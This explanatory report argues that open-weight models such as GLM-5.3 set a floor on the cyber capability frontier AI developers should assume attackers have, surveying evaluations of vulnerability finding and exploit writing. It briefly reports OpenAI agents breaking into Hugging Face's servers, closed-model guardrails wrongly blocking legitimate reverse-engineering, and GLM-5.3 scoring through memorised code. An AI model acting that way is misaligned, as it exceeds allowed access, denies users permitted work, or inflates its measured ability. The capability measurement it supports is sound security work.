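# Open-weight models as a floor on the cyber capability AI developers should assume attackers have

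## The argument and the terms it uses

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, modify and run on suitable hardware. The parameters, or weights, are the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and they represent what the model has learned, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, runs on computers that its developer or a licensed host controls. Users send it requests over a network and have no access to the weights.

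During 2026, the best open-weight models became good enough at hacking tasks that some security researchers and companies began to treat them as a capability floor, the least AI assistance a defender should assume an attacker has. The idea matters most for companies that build frontier models, the most capable models at a given date. Thieves have good reason to target these companies, which also restrict access to their strongest models and may be tempted to count that restriction as part of their defence.

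### What a developer gives up when it publishes weights

According to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*, a fully open-source release includes the training data and source code as well as the weights, but most open-weight developers keep their training data and training code secret. The difference hardly matters to an attacker, who needs only the weights to run a model.

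A developer has more control over a closed model after release than over an open-weight one. In an example from CBS News, Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. It banned and reported the accounts and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards, the measures that make a model decline or block harmful requests. It could do all of this only because the requests passed through its systems. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), a developer that makes a model's weights public permanently loses the ability to watch for misuse, decide who uses the model, improve the safeguards on every copy as weaknesses emerge, or withdraw the model. Anyone who holds the weights can also remove the safeguards built into them.

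The developer of an open-weight model may run its own hosted service and ban people from it, but a banned user can run a copy elsewhere. When the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) announced its model GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it held the weights back for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety and security controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Once it released the weights, Z.ai could no longer change every copy.

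Legitimate users want the same permanence. They can run the model without sending data to a provider, and no provider can change or retire their copy. In the summer of 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used open-weight models to investigate a break-in to its servers by OpenAI's agents. CBS News reports that it turned to them because the guardrails on closed models had wrongly flagged its reverse-engineering work as an attack and blocked it.

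The floor can rise but not fall, because nobody can recall model weights after they have been downloaded. A developer can take a dangerous closed model offline, but a capability that has appeared in open weights stays available, even if defenders later fix many of the flaws it was good at finding.

### The argument in five steps

Joshua Saxe put most of the argument together in June 2026, after Z.ai released GLM-5.3's predecessor. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, held that attackers using AI agents had faced serious friction until that release and that nothing now stopped them from running long security tasks in private. Written out in full, with the frontier developer as the defender, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

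1. Open-weight models reach the cyber capability of frontier closed models after a lag of some months.
2. Capable attackers can obtain these open-weight models and run them.
3. The models give real help in an attack.
4. A developer's access controls (vetting, tiered access, account bans) cover only its own models.
5. So the developer's threat model, its written account of who might attack, what they can do and which defences must hold, should start from open-weight capability.

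Evidence on the first premise comes from tests that give open-weight and closed models the same tasks. The evaluator finds the closed model that an open one matches and counts the months between their releases. AISI gets a lag of 4 to 7 months this way, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, gets a similar figure for GLM-5.3 from a combined score. This lag measures how long open models took to match earlier closed ones. AISI found, for example, that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well on separate hacking tasks as closed models from February. By June, Anthropic had already announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave only to selected partners, and AISI had seen in that model and in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 some of the largest jumps since its testing began. If the frontier includes restricted models, the lag does not show how long an open model will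 take to match Mythos Preview, and AISI warns against using its result to predict this.

The evidence for the second premise consists of file sizes, hardware and prices. Saxe estimated that GLM-5.2 would run privately on eight H200s, which are Nvidia data-centre processors, and that cut-down versions would need less. That hardware is within reach of an organised criminal group but probably beyond most lone amateurs, so the premise depends on the word "capable". In June, Saxe also predicted a black market in which people with the hardware would sell access to people without it. If he is right, attackers could pay a subscription fee instead of obtaining the hardware themselves.

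Experiments and reports of real attacks both provide evidence on whether the models help attackers. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, describes an experiment with the Firefox browser at the research group Epoch AI. Firefox's developers publish the code of a security fix before the updated browser reaches users, so anyone can use the fix to work out the flaw in the meantime. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits (code that uses a flaw to gain unauthorised access) for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. An attacker would still have to bring a victim to a malicious website and then make use of whatever the exploit obtained. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, also says of this experiment that finding an exploit is one of several steps. This is consistent with the premise, which is that the models help attackers,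 not that they carry out whole attacks. But a developer should not assume that a model able to write an exploit is also able to steal the developer's model weights.

The fourth premise is close to true by definition. Anthropic can vet every user of Mythos Preview without affecting a copy of GLM-5.3 on someone else's machine. One possible exception is distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested Z.ai may have built GLM-5.2 this way, using outputs from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios, and the claim remains unproven. If it were true, closed developers' access controls would indirectly affect the floor, because tighter limits on copying would lengthen the lag.

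Besides its four premises, the argument needs the assumption that a defender should plan against help that is readily available to attackers, even without proof that they use it. Without this assumption, a conclusion about what a developer ought to plan for does not follow from premises about what attackers can get. People who accept every fact in the argument can still disagree about the assumption.

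### Could, do, and should assume

Discussions of this subject tend to conflate three claims: that attackers could have near-frontier help from open-weight models, that they do use it, and that a prudent defender should assume they have it. Each claim needs different evidence, and the first can be true while the second is false.

Tests and hardware prices are evidence for the first claim but not the second. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, reviewed the abuse reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish and concluded that attackers mostly use language models to speed up their existing work and rarely for novel attacks. But these reports rest largely on what the companies can see on their own services. An attacker running GLM-5.3 on their own hardware has no account for these companies to ban and would not appear in such reports,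 however common the practice became.

That weakness is also a reason not to assume, without evidence, that such attackers exist. Semafor, citing the New York Times, reported in August 2026 that Boko Haram militants in Nigeria were planning attacks with AI, and that most of the AI they used was closed. Those are not cyberattacks, but the case shows that people with strong reasons to avoid monitoring may still choose the convenient product.

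Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, has pressed the objection furthest. A few weeks before the end of October, he argued that GLM-5.3 had crossed the threshold people feared in Mythos Preview, that its weights had been public for over a month, and that there was little public evidence that much had changed. A run of critical vulnerability disclosures followed, which people nicknamed "Black October". On 30 October he wrote that he largely stood by his view but was nervous about it. His caution seems right, because a disclosure shows that somebody found a flaw, but not whether an attacker used it or which model, if any, helped. Evidence on the second claim was thin on both sides at that point.

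The third claim can hold without the second if being caught unprepared is worse than preparing. The security vendor Infoblox tells companies to assume that attackers will eventually have extremely capable AI, because they cannot count on policymakers to prevent it. Infoblox sells defences, so it gains if companies agree. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre makes a weaker recommendation, that defenders should assume "at least some attackers" already have capable AI tools, as quoted on an unsigned wiki page, LLM Wiki's *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities*.

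The difference between "some attackers" and "every capable attacker" matters very little for how strong a frontier developer's defences should be, because they have to hold against the best-equipped attacker either way. It matters a good deal for how many attacks the developer should expect. *Offense at Scale*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking ability, points out that many security programmes implicitly rely on skilled attackers being scarce. They are built on the assumption that sophisticated operations will be selective and that periodic reviews will catch the few that break through. That arrangement may last a while longer if only some attackers have strong AI help. If most of them do, the number of serious attempts no longer depends on how many experts exist.

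### A floor is neither a forecast nor an upper limit

A developer that sets a capability floor is deciding which attacks its defences must survive, much as an engineer designs a bridge for a load that may never cross it. A year without such an attack would not prove the decision wrong. A forecast, by contrast, states how probable something is. For example, in its assessment of the period to 2027, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judges it "highly likely" that the spread of AI tools will give more state and non-state groups the means to break into systems.

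Attackers may have more capability than the floor. A state intelligence service may have its own models. A criminal may get into a closed model through a stolen account, and a good scaffold (the software that gives a model tools, memory and a procedure to follow) can get more out of the same weights. AISI thinks its own setup slightly underestimated open-weight models, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. Attacks also depend on things other than AI capability. A commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI argues that if attackers and defenders have comparable tools, the advantage will move to areas where people still add something, such as niche skills or insiders. A developer that planned only for outsiders with GLM-5.3 would miss the threat from disgruntled employees.

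How high the floor sits is a separate question, and the answer depends heavily on the task, so the claim that a model is "near-frontier" needs testing each time. The company Vals ran models against two simulated corporate networks. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, summarising a WIRED article, reports that DeepSeek's open-weight model achieved 73% of the objectives and a restricted OpenAI model about 81%, which seems fair to call near. The gap was wider on the harder network, where DeepSeek's model reached 21 of 31 objectives and OpenAI's reached 27. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was much further behind at writing exploits. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that US and UK government testers gave it 41 exploit-writing tasks and it never achieved the most severe outcome, running code of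 the attacker's choice, while the strongest closed models with their safeguards off averaged 20.

Familiar test material can also make a model look stronger than it is. Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that code the model had memorised contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. Closed models also draw on memorised code, so the comparison between open and closed models may be fair even where both scores are too high. A frontier developer's internal code is private, so no outside model should have memorised it, but much of the software underneath is open source, and models will know it well.

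A short lag can also mean a large difference in capability. In April 2026, the UK government told businesses that frontier capabilities were doubling every four months by AISI's measure, compared with every eight months previously (Wired-Gov, *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*). Taken literally, this means a model four months behind has half the frontier's capability, and one seven months behind has about 30% (2 to the power of −7/4). Only a test can settle whether 30% of the frontier's capability is enough to break into a particular company.

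In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write that the open-weight model GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, has strong capabilities for building complete exploits on its own. They consider this an important threshold for open-weight models. Anthropic sells closed models and had justified restricting Mythos Preview as a head start for defenders, so outside checks matter more. In one such check, by Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multistage attack scenarios at least once each, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

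### What a frontier developer protects, and from whom

An AI developer has four main kinds of asset to protect. The most important is the weights of its closed models, because a thief who copies them can use the models without being monitored or banned, and the developer can't withdraw them, just as with an open-weight release. Training code would help a rival or a state build the next model. Internal models may be stronger than anything the public has seen, and their safeguards may be unfinished or switched off for research. Customer data includes people's documents, code and conversations. An attacker may need only one careless employee's password to get customer data, but stealing the weights means moving a very large file out unnoticed, so the same AI assistance may help more with one asset than with another.

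*Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, advises companies to revise their threat models regularly as attackers adopt AI and the balance between attack and defence shifts. It covers misuse of a developer's models, but the advice also applies to the developer's own networks. Timing is a problem there, because security work takes time to finish and then has to last.

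Suppose a developer orders a redesign of its weight storage at time *t*, the work takes *D* months, and open-weight models trail the closed frontier (released models only) by *L* months. When the work ends, open-weight models will match the closed frontier as it stood at *t* + *D* − *L*. If *D* is twelve months and *L* is between four and seven, that is five to eight months after the order. Attackers could therefore download models stronger than the best closed model available at the time of the order as soon as the new defences came into use, and their capability would keep improving for as long as the defences stayed in use.

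The calculation assumes a steady lag, which AISI explicitly declines to promise. If the lag grew to more than a year, the floor on delivery day would be below the frontier on the day of the order. Even so, further increases in capability should be no surprise. The Frontier Model Forum said the latest jump in frontier cyber capabilities followed an existing trend, which it expects to continue. A developer that specifies its defences against the open-weight models available today is therefore planning for the wrong date, even if it measures those models perfectly.

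## Tests on separate hacking tasks

The simplest way to compare models is to give each one the same self-contained problem, such as a program with a flaw in it, and check whether its answer is right. No single problem amounts to an attack, but an evaluator can run dozens of them on every new model, open or closed, and keep the results for years. These tests are therefore well suited to measuring how far open models lag behind closed ones.

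### The AI Security Institute's comparison

AISI calls its problems narrow cyber tasks. They cover finding and exploiting flaws, attacking websites, cryptography and reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. The full set has 96 tasks. For its July 2026 comparison, AISI used 70 of them, so that it could set new models beside older results, and sorted them by the human experience they call for:

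| Level | Experience a person would typically need | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background, little cybersecurity | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1 to 3 years in cybersecurity | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

Each model had five attempts at every task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes, so the limit roughly caps how much work it can do in each attempt.

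GLM-5.2 matched two closed models from February, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, at all four levels. DeepSeek V4-Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, mostly in reverse engineering, but AISI got round this by asking again, so the refusals probably didn't lower its score much.

Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had trailed by 6 to 10 months. AISI ran those earlier tests internally and reports only the range, so outsiders cannot check which models it compared.

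The evidence that GLM-5.2 matches February's closed models is weakest on the expert tasks, which a frontier developer would care about most. There are only eight of these tasks, so solving one more of them on every attempt raises a model's expert score by 12.5 percentage points, but its overall score by only 1.4.

### From a score to a lag

The lag runs from the release of the earliest closed model with a comparable score to the release of the open-weight model. For GLM-5.2 on the narrow tasks, it is four months, from February to June 2026. The main judgement is which scores count as comparable, and AISI does not say how close they must be.

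If a second evaluator judged from the same results that GLM-5.2 fell slightly short of Opus 4.6 and belonged with Opus 4.5, from November 2025, the lag would become just under seven months. This disagreement is realistic, since AISI itself matched GLM-5.2 to Opus 4.5 in its simulated networks. That match produced the upper end of AISI's "4 to 7 months" estimate.

A looser standard of comparability either lengthens the lag or leaves it unchanged, because it lets older and weaker closed models qualify as the earliest match. An evaluator who used the latest match instead would get a shorter lag. Differences of a month or two between published estimates may therefore come from the matching rule, and I would not read much into them without knowing which rule each estimate used.

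The choice of release date also affects the lag, though less. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 but planned to publish its weights later, by 27 July, according to UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. For an attacker who wants a private copy, the lag lasts until the weights are published.

The lag can also shorten because the frontier is moving faster, even if open-weight models have not improved relative to closed ones. AISI tracks the frontier's speed with the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* puts the doubling time of the frontier's horizon at 8 months as of November 2025 and 4.7 months as of February 2026. A model with half the frontier's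 horizon would be 8 months behind at the first rate and 4.7 months behind at the second. If the frontier sped up between the two estimates, that alone could account for much of the shorter lag.

The newer estimate, however, covers the whole period since late 2024, including the months in which AISI measured lags of 6 to 10 months. If the frontier was already doubling every 4.7 months then, the 2025 open-weight models had roughly 23% to 41% of the frontier's time horizon, while GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro, four and five months behind, had 48% to 55%, so open-weight models did narrow the gap. This is probably the better reading, since it uses more data, but the trend leaves out Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which were both well ahead of it. The gap to the actual frontier in June, including restricted models, was therefore larger.

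### Where the narrow tasks run out

AISI's narrow tasks can't measure that distance, because the newest closed models solve nearly all of them. Only six tasks would take a human expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take twelve. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt within the 2.5-million-token limit. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt within the limit, and solved the sixth every time once AISI lifted it. AISI keeps the limit partly because success rates without it are too high to calculate a time horizon.

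The method will therefore stop working when an open-weight model also scores close to 100%. It would then match that model to Mythos Preview, the earliest closed model with a comparable score, even if Mythos Preview were much better at harder tasks.

AISI had said it would test Kimi K3 on the same basis as GLM-5.2, but because of how K3 was hosted, UK AISI / CAISI ran only a selection of tests. K3 beat GLM-5.2 at exploit-writing and on a simulated network, but their assessment gives no narrow-task score. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published in December, also concerns a simulated network, and Barry's estimate for GLM-5.3 comes from a combined score. The four-month figure therefore describes one open-weight model in June 2026, and applying it to K3 or GLM-5.3 would require a new test.

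### A second estimate from time horizons

Lyptus Research, an AI safety research organisation, arrived at a similar lag with different tasks. Its study, *Offensive Cybersecurity Time Horizons*, borrows a method from METR, a non-profit that measures how long a task AI models can complete. Researchers first establish how long each task takes a skilled person. They then run a model on all the tasks and fit a curve to its successes and failures. In its usual form, the curve gives the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* as

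$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{b}}$$

where *b* sets how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer and *h* is the 50% time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half.

The study used 291 tasks from seven benchmarks, and ten professional offensive security practitioners helped calibrate the task times. According to an unsigned summary, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, the tasks range from a short terminal command that takes five seconds to a hacking competition challenge that takes 6.8 hours. Lyptus built on an earlier version of the measurement from June 2025, which Peters (2025) described in *Extending cyber task horizons*. In that version, each model had one attempt at each task, and the best models of the time had a horizon of only six minutes.

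By early 2026, the best models had reached horizons of 3.1 hours (GPT-5.3 Codex) and 3.2 hours (Opus 4.6), according to the study's figures as quoted in *Import AI 452* (Clark, 2026). The open-weight model GLM-5, a predecessor of GLM-5.2, was 5.7 months behind the closed frontier. Horizons for models released since 2024 also doubled every 5.7 months, which would give GLM-5 half the frontier's horizon. However, the two newest closed models were above that trend, so GLM-5 may have had less than half their horizons.

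Lyptus's agreement with AISI is encouraging, but the two studies are not fully independent. Both used self-contained tasks, compared open-weight models with some of the same closed models, and set limits of about two million tokens. Lyptus's estimate of the lag also rests on a single recent open-weight model.

The token limit has a large effect on the measured horizon. When Lyptus raised it from two million to ten million tokens, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. That is about 1.8 doublings, equivalent to about ten months of progress at one doubling every 5.7 months, which is more than the lag between open and closed models. If an evaluator gave closed models the larger budget and open ones the smaller, the lag would appear about ten months longer than it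 is.

The 10.5-hour estimate is uncertain, though. According to the unsigned summary, Lyptus re-ran only the tasks GPT-5.3 Codex had failed, which gave the model a second chance as well as a bigger budget. If the summary's task lengths are correct, 10.5 hours is also longer than any task in the study, so the estimate depends on the fitted curve continuing the same way beyond the data.

To check whether its token limit had affected the result, AISI repeated the comparison on all 96 tasks with 50 million tokens per task. Each open-weight model still matched the same closed models, which is good evidence that the four- and five-month lags do not depend on the lower limit. The test doesn't show how Mythos Preview would compare with GLM-5.2 at 50 million tokens, and AISI has found that recent models gain disproportionately from higher limits.

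### How a message limit can create a gap

CTI-REALM, a test of defensive work, is a clear example of a limit distorting a comparison. A model reads a report about an intrusion, works out which system logs would have recorded it, searches them and writes a rule to detect the same behaviour in future. The published rules allow 70 messages per task. A model that runs out before submitting an answer gets zero for the whole task, even if it had already passed some stages.

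In *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights*, Garg, Gottumukkala and colleagues (2026) ran 19 open-weight and 7 closed models on 50 CTI-REALM tasks, first with the published message limit and then with up to 300 messages. The open-weight model DeepSeek-v4-flash ran out of messages on 12 tasks under the published limit and scored 0.51 out of 1. With enough messages to finish every task, it scored 0.62. OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6-sol scored about 0.68 under both settings. The gap between the two models therefore fell from about 0.17 to about 0.06, which suggests that much of the original gap arose because DeepSeek-v4-flash worked slowly.

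The best open-weight and closed models scored about the same whether the limit was 70 or 300 messages. At 70, the open-weight Kimi K3 led GPT-5.6-sol by 0.01, well within the margin of error. At 300, the open-weight GLM-5.3-flash had the top score, 0.74, but a separate run of the same model scored 0.70, which would have put it third. Garg and colleagues therefore claim only parity between the top models.

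Even that parity depends on the scoring, because the benchmark grades the results a model pastes into its answer and never runs the search the model wrote. When Garg and colleagues ran the searches themselves, the median closed model scored 0.71 and the median open-weight model 0.57, a wider gap than under the benchmark's own scoring, although the best models of each kind remained close. Writing detection rules is a defender's job, so none of these scores measures how well a model attacks. They are useful here as a warning that, before estimating a lag from any score, an evaluator should check how many attempts ended because the model ran out of messages or tokens.

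### What short tasks leave out

A solved task is good evidence that a model has a particular skill. Evaluators know the answer, so there is little dispute about whether the model succeeded, and they can give the same task to a new model a year later. The difficulty ratings are less exact because AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the others. It has few timings for the six longest tasks.

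Tasks with known answers are also easier than real targets in one respect, because whoever sets the task has made sure that a solution exists. An attacker looking at a company's servers doesn't know whether there is a usable flaw, where it might be or when to give up. Solutions to public competition challenges may also have been in a model's training data, and Irregular's finding about memorised code in GLM-5.3's results strengthens that concern.

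The scores may understate the danger when an attacker can retry. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds on 20% of them has a 67% chance of at least one success in five (1 − 0.8⁵). An attacker working on a private copy of some software can retry freely and keep whatever works, but on a live network a failed attempt may crash a server or set off an alarm. AISI's narrow tasks don't test for these consequences, and AISI says its results don't show how these capabilities would carry over to defended, real-world systems.

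The most important thing these tests leave out is the work of joining the steps together. GPT-5.3-Codex is one of the closed models that GLM-5.2 matched on AISI's tasks. In Irregular's *Model Evaluation* of GPT-5.3-Codex, it did well on single tasks but completed none of the multistage attack scenarios. Its performance fell when a task called for prolonged coordination or time-sensitive decisions. GLM-5.2 was also strongest on single tasks in Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, where it solved three that required multi-step exploitation and a change of approach after a first failure. So when an open-weight model matches a closed model on short tasks, the closed model may not yet be able to carry out a long attack alone.

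How much this should reassure a developer depends on the attacker. A lone amateur needs the model to plan the operation as well as carry it out, and results on short tasks are weak evidence that it can. A skilled team can do the planning itself and give the model one well-defined problem at a time. Irregular judged that GPT-5.3-Codex was already useful in this way, easing bottlenecks in finding and exploiting flaws when tasks were clearly defined. Skilled teams are the attackers most likely to try to steal a frontier developer's weights, so the narrow-task results are a fairly direct measure of how much open-weight models can help them.

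## Tests on finding and exploiting software flaws

A skilled team that gives a model one problem at a time will mostly want it to find flaws in the software a target runs and to write working exploits for them. Epoch AI points out in its assessment of the claims about Mythos Preview that an attacker who breaks in through a software flaw needs both the flaw and a working exploit. Open-weight models come close to many closed ones at finding flaws. They were far behind at writing exploits until August 2026, when Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.3 had closed about half of the gap.

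### From a suspicion to a working exploit

Finding and exploiting a flaw begins when a person or a model reads some code and suspects that a certain input would make it misbehave. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) divides the rest of the process into 16 milestones, grouped in five steps. Its target is V8, the engine that runs the code of web pages in Chrome and several other browsers.

1. Reach the flaw: an input makes the program run the faulty lines.
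2. Trigger it: the program crashes or misbehaves where a repaired version does not, which proves that the flaw is real.
3. Gain partial control: the attacker can read and change chosen data, but only inside the sandbox, a walled-off area of V8's memory.
4. Escape the sandbox: the attacker can read and change the rest of the program's memory.
5. Take over: the program runs instructions of the attacker's choice, which security researchers call arbitrary code execution.

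The later steps take most of the effort. When Mythos Preview reached code execution, it typically had partial control by turn 60 but needed 110 to 200 turns to finish. A turn is one round of thinking and one action.

Some flaws take far less work to exploit. If a website looks up customer records by number without checking who is asking, anyone can get another customer's record by changing the number in the request. Whoever finds this flaw can therefore already exploit it. The distinction between finding and exploiting flaws matters most for hardened programs such as browsers, and much less for a carelessly written customer portal.

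### Finding flaws

CyberGym, a test from the University of California, Berkeley, contains 1,507 known flaws from 188 open-source projects. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, gives the model a score of 84.5%. It lists 83.8% for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's publicly available counterpart to the restricted Mythos models, and 83.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The GLM-5.3 score comes from a single run by Z.ai, and its lead over Fable 5 is only about ten flaws, so a second run could easily reverse the order.

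A model succeeds on CyberGym when it makes a program crash through a flaw already on record, although people often describe the benchmark as a test of finding flaws. That corresponds to the triggering step, and a crash alone proves little about software nobody has checked. When CyberGym's creators looked for new flaws, manual review reduced 759 raw crashes to nine confirmed flaws, according to *GLM-5.3*, an article by the Italian technology company noze.

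The score also depends heavily on the scaffold. GLM-5.2 scored 77.2% in Z.ai's table, but Tencent's *Xuanwu Atuin AI on CyberGym* (2026) reports 84.8% for the same model inside a multi-agent security system, which is higher than every model in the table, including GLM-5.3. The security vendor TrendAI (2026) claims its system scored about 13 points above Mythos 5, and roughly 30% of that system's successful proofs involved no calls to a language model. CyberGym therefore no longer separates the leading models very well, but it does show that an older open-weight model in a good scaffold can match a newer closed model in a plain one.

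Three security companies have published smaller tests. All three sell AI tools for finding flaws, so they have an interest in showing that the system around a model matters.

Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, tested whether models could spot missing access checks in real open-source applications, like the one in the customer-record example. In Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026), published in June, GLM-5.2 scored 39%. The best Claude configuration, Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, scored 37%. The measure is F1, which combines precision *P*, the share of reported flaws that are real, with recall *R*, the share of real flaws that the model reports:

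$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Semgrep warned that the result came from one run of one task on one dataset, and the two models ran in different scaffolds. Semgrep's own product, which used closed models, scored 53% and 61%.

GLM-5.2 had lost its lead by August. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026) tested models on four codebases with 144 confirmed flaws of this kind. Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5 had an F1 of 51.0%, from 76.5% precision and 38.2% recall. Kimi K3 had the highest F1 of the open-weight models at 36.9%, while GLM-5.2 fell to 26.8% and GLM-5.3 scored 20.0%. Mythos scored about 23.7%, but its ranking is weak evidence about the model because Semgrep could run it only inside Anthropic's scanning product, which looks for many other kinds of flaw, and used a different method to match its findings to the known flaws. GPT-5.6 Sol's recall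 varied 6.5-fold across three scaffolds, a larger difference than any between models.

The August scores are unstable too. In a post eleven days earlier, Semgrep had reported 65.6% for Opus 5 and 23.8% for GLM-5.3. GLM-5.3 scored below GLM-5.2 in both posts, although it beat GLM-5.2 by seven points on CyberGym. Semgrep had not ruled out ordinary variation between runs. Alternatively, Z.ai's improvements may help with crashes but not with missing access checks, where there is no dangerous line of code to notice.

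Variation between scans can be useful to an attacker. In *Grounded or Gamed?* (2026), Semgrep scanned its hardest codebase five times with each model. The open and closed models all found about 15% of the 27 flaws in it per scan, and all missed the same 19. But the closed models kept finding the same few flaws, while GLM-5.2 found different ones on different scans and reached 22% over the five. That is a drawback for a company that wants dependable scans, but an attacker needs only one usable flaw and can keep scanning, especially if each scan is cheap. The web hosting company Vercel estimates in *DeepsecBench* that one pass over a production codebase would cost roughly $1,200 with Kimi K3 and over $5,000 with the top-scoring OpenAI model.

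*Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up* (Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini) reports a test by Hacktron, which sells automated security reviews. Hacktron ran eight models in its own scaffold and had them look for 15 flaws in one web application, all patched after the models' training data ended. Weighted by severity, the closed model GPT-5.5 scored 89% (11 flaws), the open-weight models DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2 scored 69% (8) and 60% (7), and Claude Opus 4.8, also closed, scored 46% (6). Two closed models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, found a critical flaw that lets an outsider take over accounts without logging in, which every open-weight model missed.

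The most favourable result for open-weight models comes from A Security's test of November 2026, as reported by Infosecurity Magazine. A Security built its own web applications, so no model could have trained on them, and gave each application 14 planted flaws and realistic defences. It gave every model the same 100 leads and ran each model three times. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run. GLM-5.3 averaged 86%, matching the best of five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI, and was the only model to find every flaw at least once. The difference between 93% and 86% is one flaw out of 14.

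A Security tested no Anthropic models. Its agents began with leads, so the test measured how well models confirm and exploit a suspected web flaw more than how well they discover one. The company is apparently the start-up that Fortune (2026) calls A, which sells automated attack testing and raised $37 million from investors including Lightspeed Venture Partners and Cyberstarts.

These tests are too small and too dependent on scaffolds to show how many months open-weight models lag behind closed ones. The best closed models clearly led in Semgrep's August test and in Hacktron's, and open-weight models led only in A Security's, but open-weight models beat some well-known closed models in all three. A frontier developer can reasonably assume that attackers with open-weight models will find many of the ordinary flaws that a closed model would find in its web applications.

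### Writing exploits

The gap is much wider in Lee and Brumley's test, and it grows with each step towards a takeover. They gave nine models 41 known flaws in V8, together with the patch for each, so the models did not have to find the flaws themselves. Each model had three attempts at each flaw, with up to 300 turns per attempt. The table covers five of the models and shows the number of flaws on which each model reached at least one milestone in each step. The last row counts only code execution. GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6 are the two open-weight models.

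| Step | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 | GLM-5.1 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the flaw | 41 | 41 | 41 | 38 | 41 |
| Trigger it | 37 | 27 | 24 | 13 | 16 |
| Gain partial control | 35 | 13 | 12 | 3 | 0 |
| Escape the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Run the attacker's code | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The publicly available closed models also failed at the last step, except that GPT-5.5 achieved code execution on one flaw when Lee and Brumley ran it in OpenAI's own Codex scaffold. In May 2026, the big difference in complete exploits was between Mythos Preview and all the other models. Open-weight models trailed the public closed models mainly at triggering flaws and gaining partial control. The weaker models often stopped making progress well before the 300-turn limit, so more turns would probably not have helped them much.

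In July, UK AISI / CAISI tested Kimi K3 on 41 exploit-writing tasks, also from ExploitBench. Kimi K3 never achieved code execution, while the strongest closed models achieved it on an average of 20 tasks. Kimi K3 scored 32% overall, GLM-5.2 scored 24%, and the strongest US models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

Kimi K3's score of 32% is the average share of milestones it reached per flaw, not the share of flaws it exploited. If all 16 milestones count equally, it reached an average of about five for each flaw. A model that completed every milestone in the first three steps on every flaw would score 9/16, or 56%, without ever leaving the sandbox.

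V8 is an unusually hard target, though. Google offers $10,000 to the first person who submits a working exploit for one of these flaws. Results on easier targets are mixed. In tests by the security vendor Forescout, all the models completed two flaw-research tasks and half of them wrote a simple exploit unaided, but only two managed a more complex one. Most of a frontier developer's internal tools are probably less hardened than V8, so an open-weight model that fails against a browser may still succeed against them.

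An unfinished exploit can also help a skilled attacker, who can take over where the model gets stuck. Irregular saw such partial progress when it gave GLM-5.2 open-ended research goals. The model reached none of them, but it read source code, built its own tools and investigated odd behaviour, and Irregular judged this work relevant to real vulnerability research.

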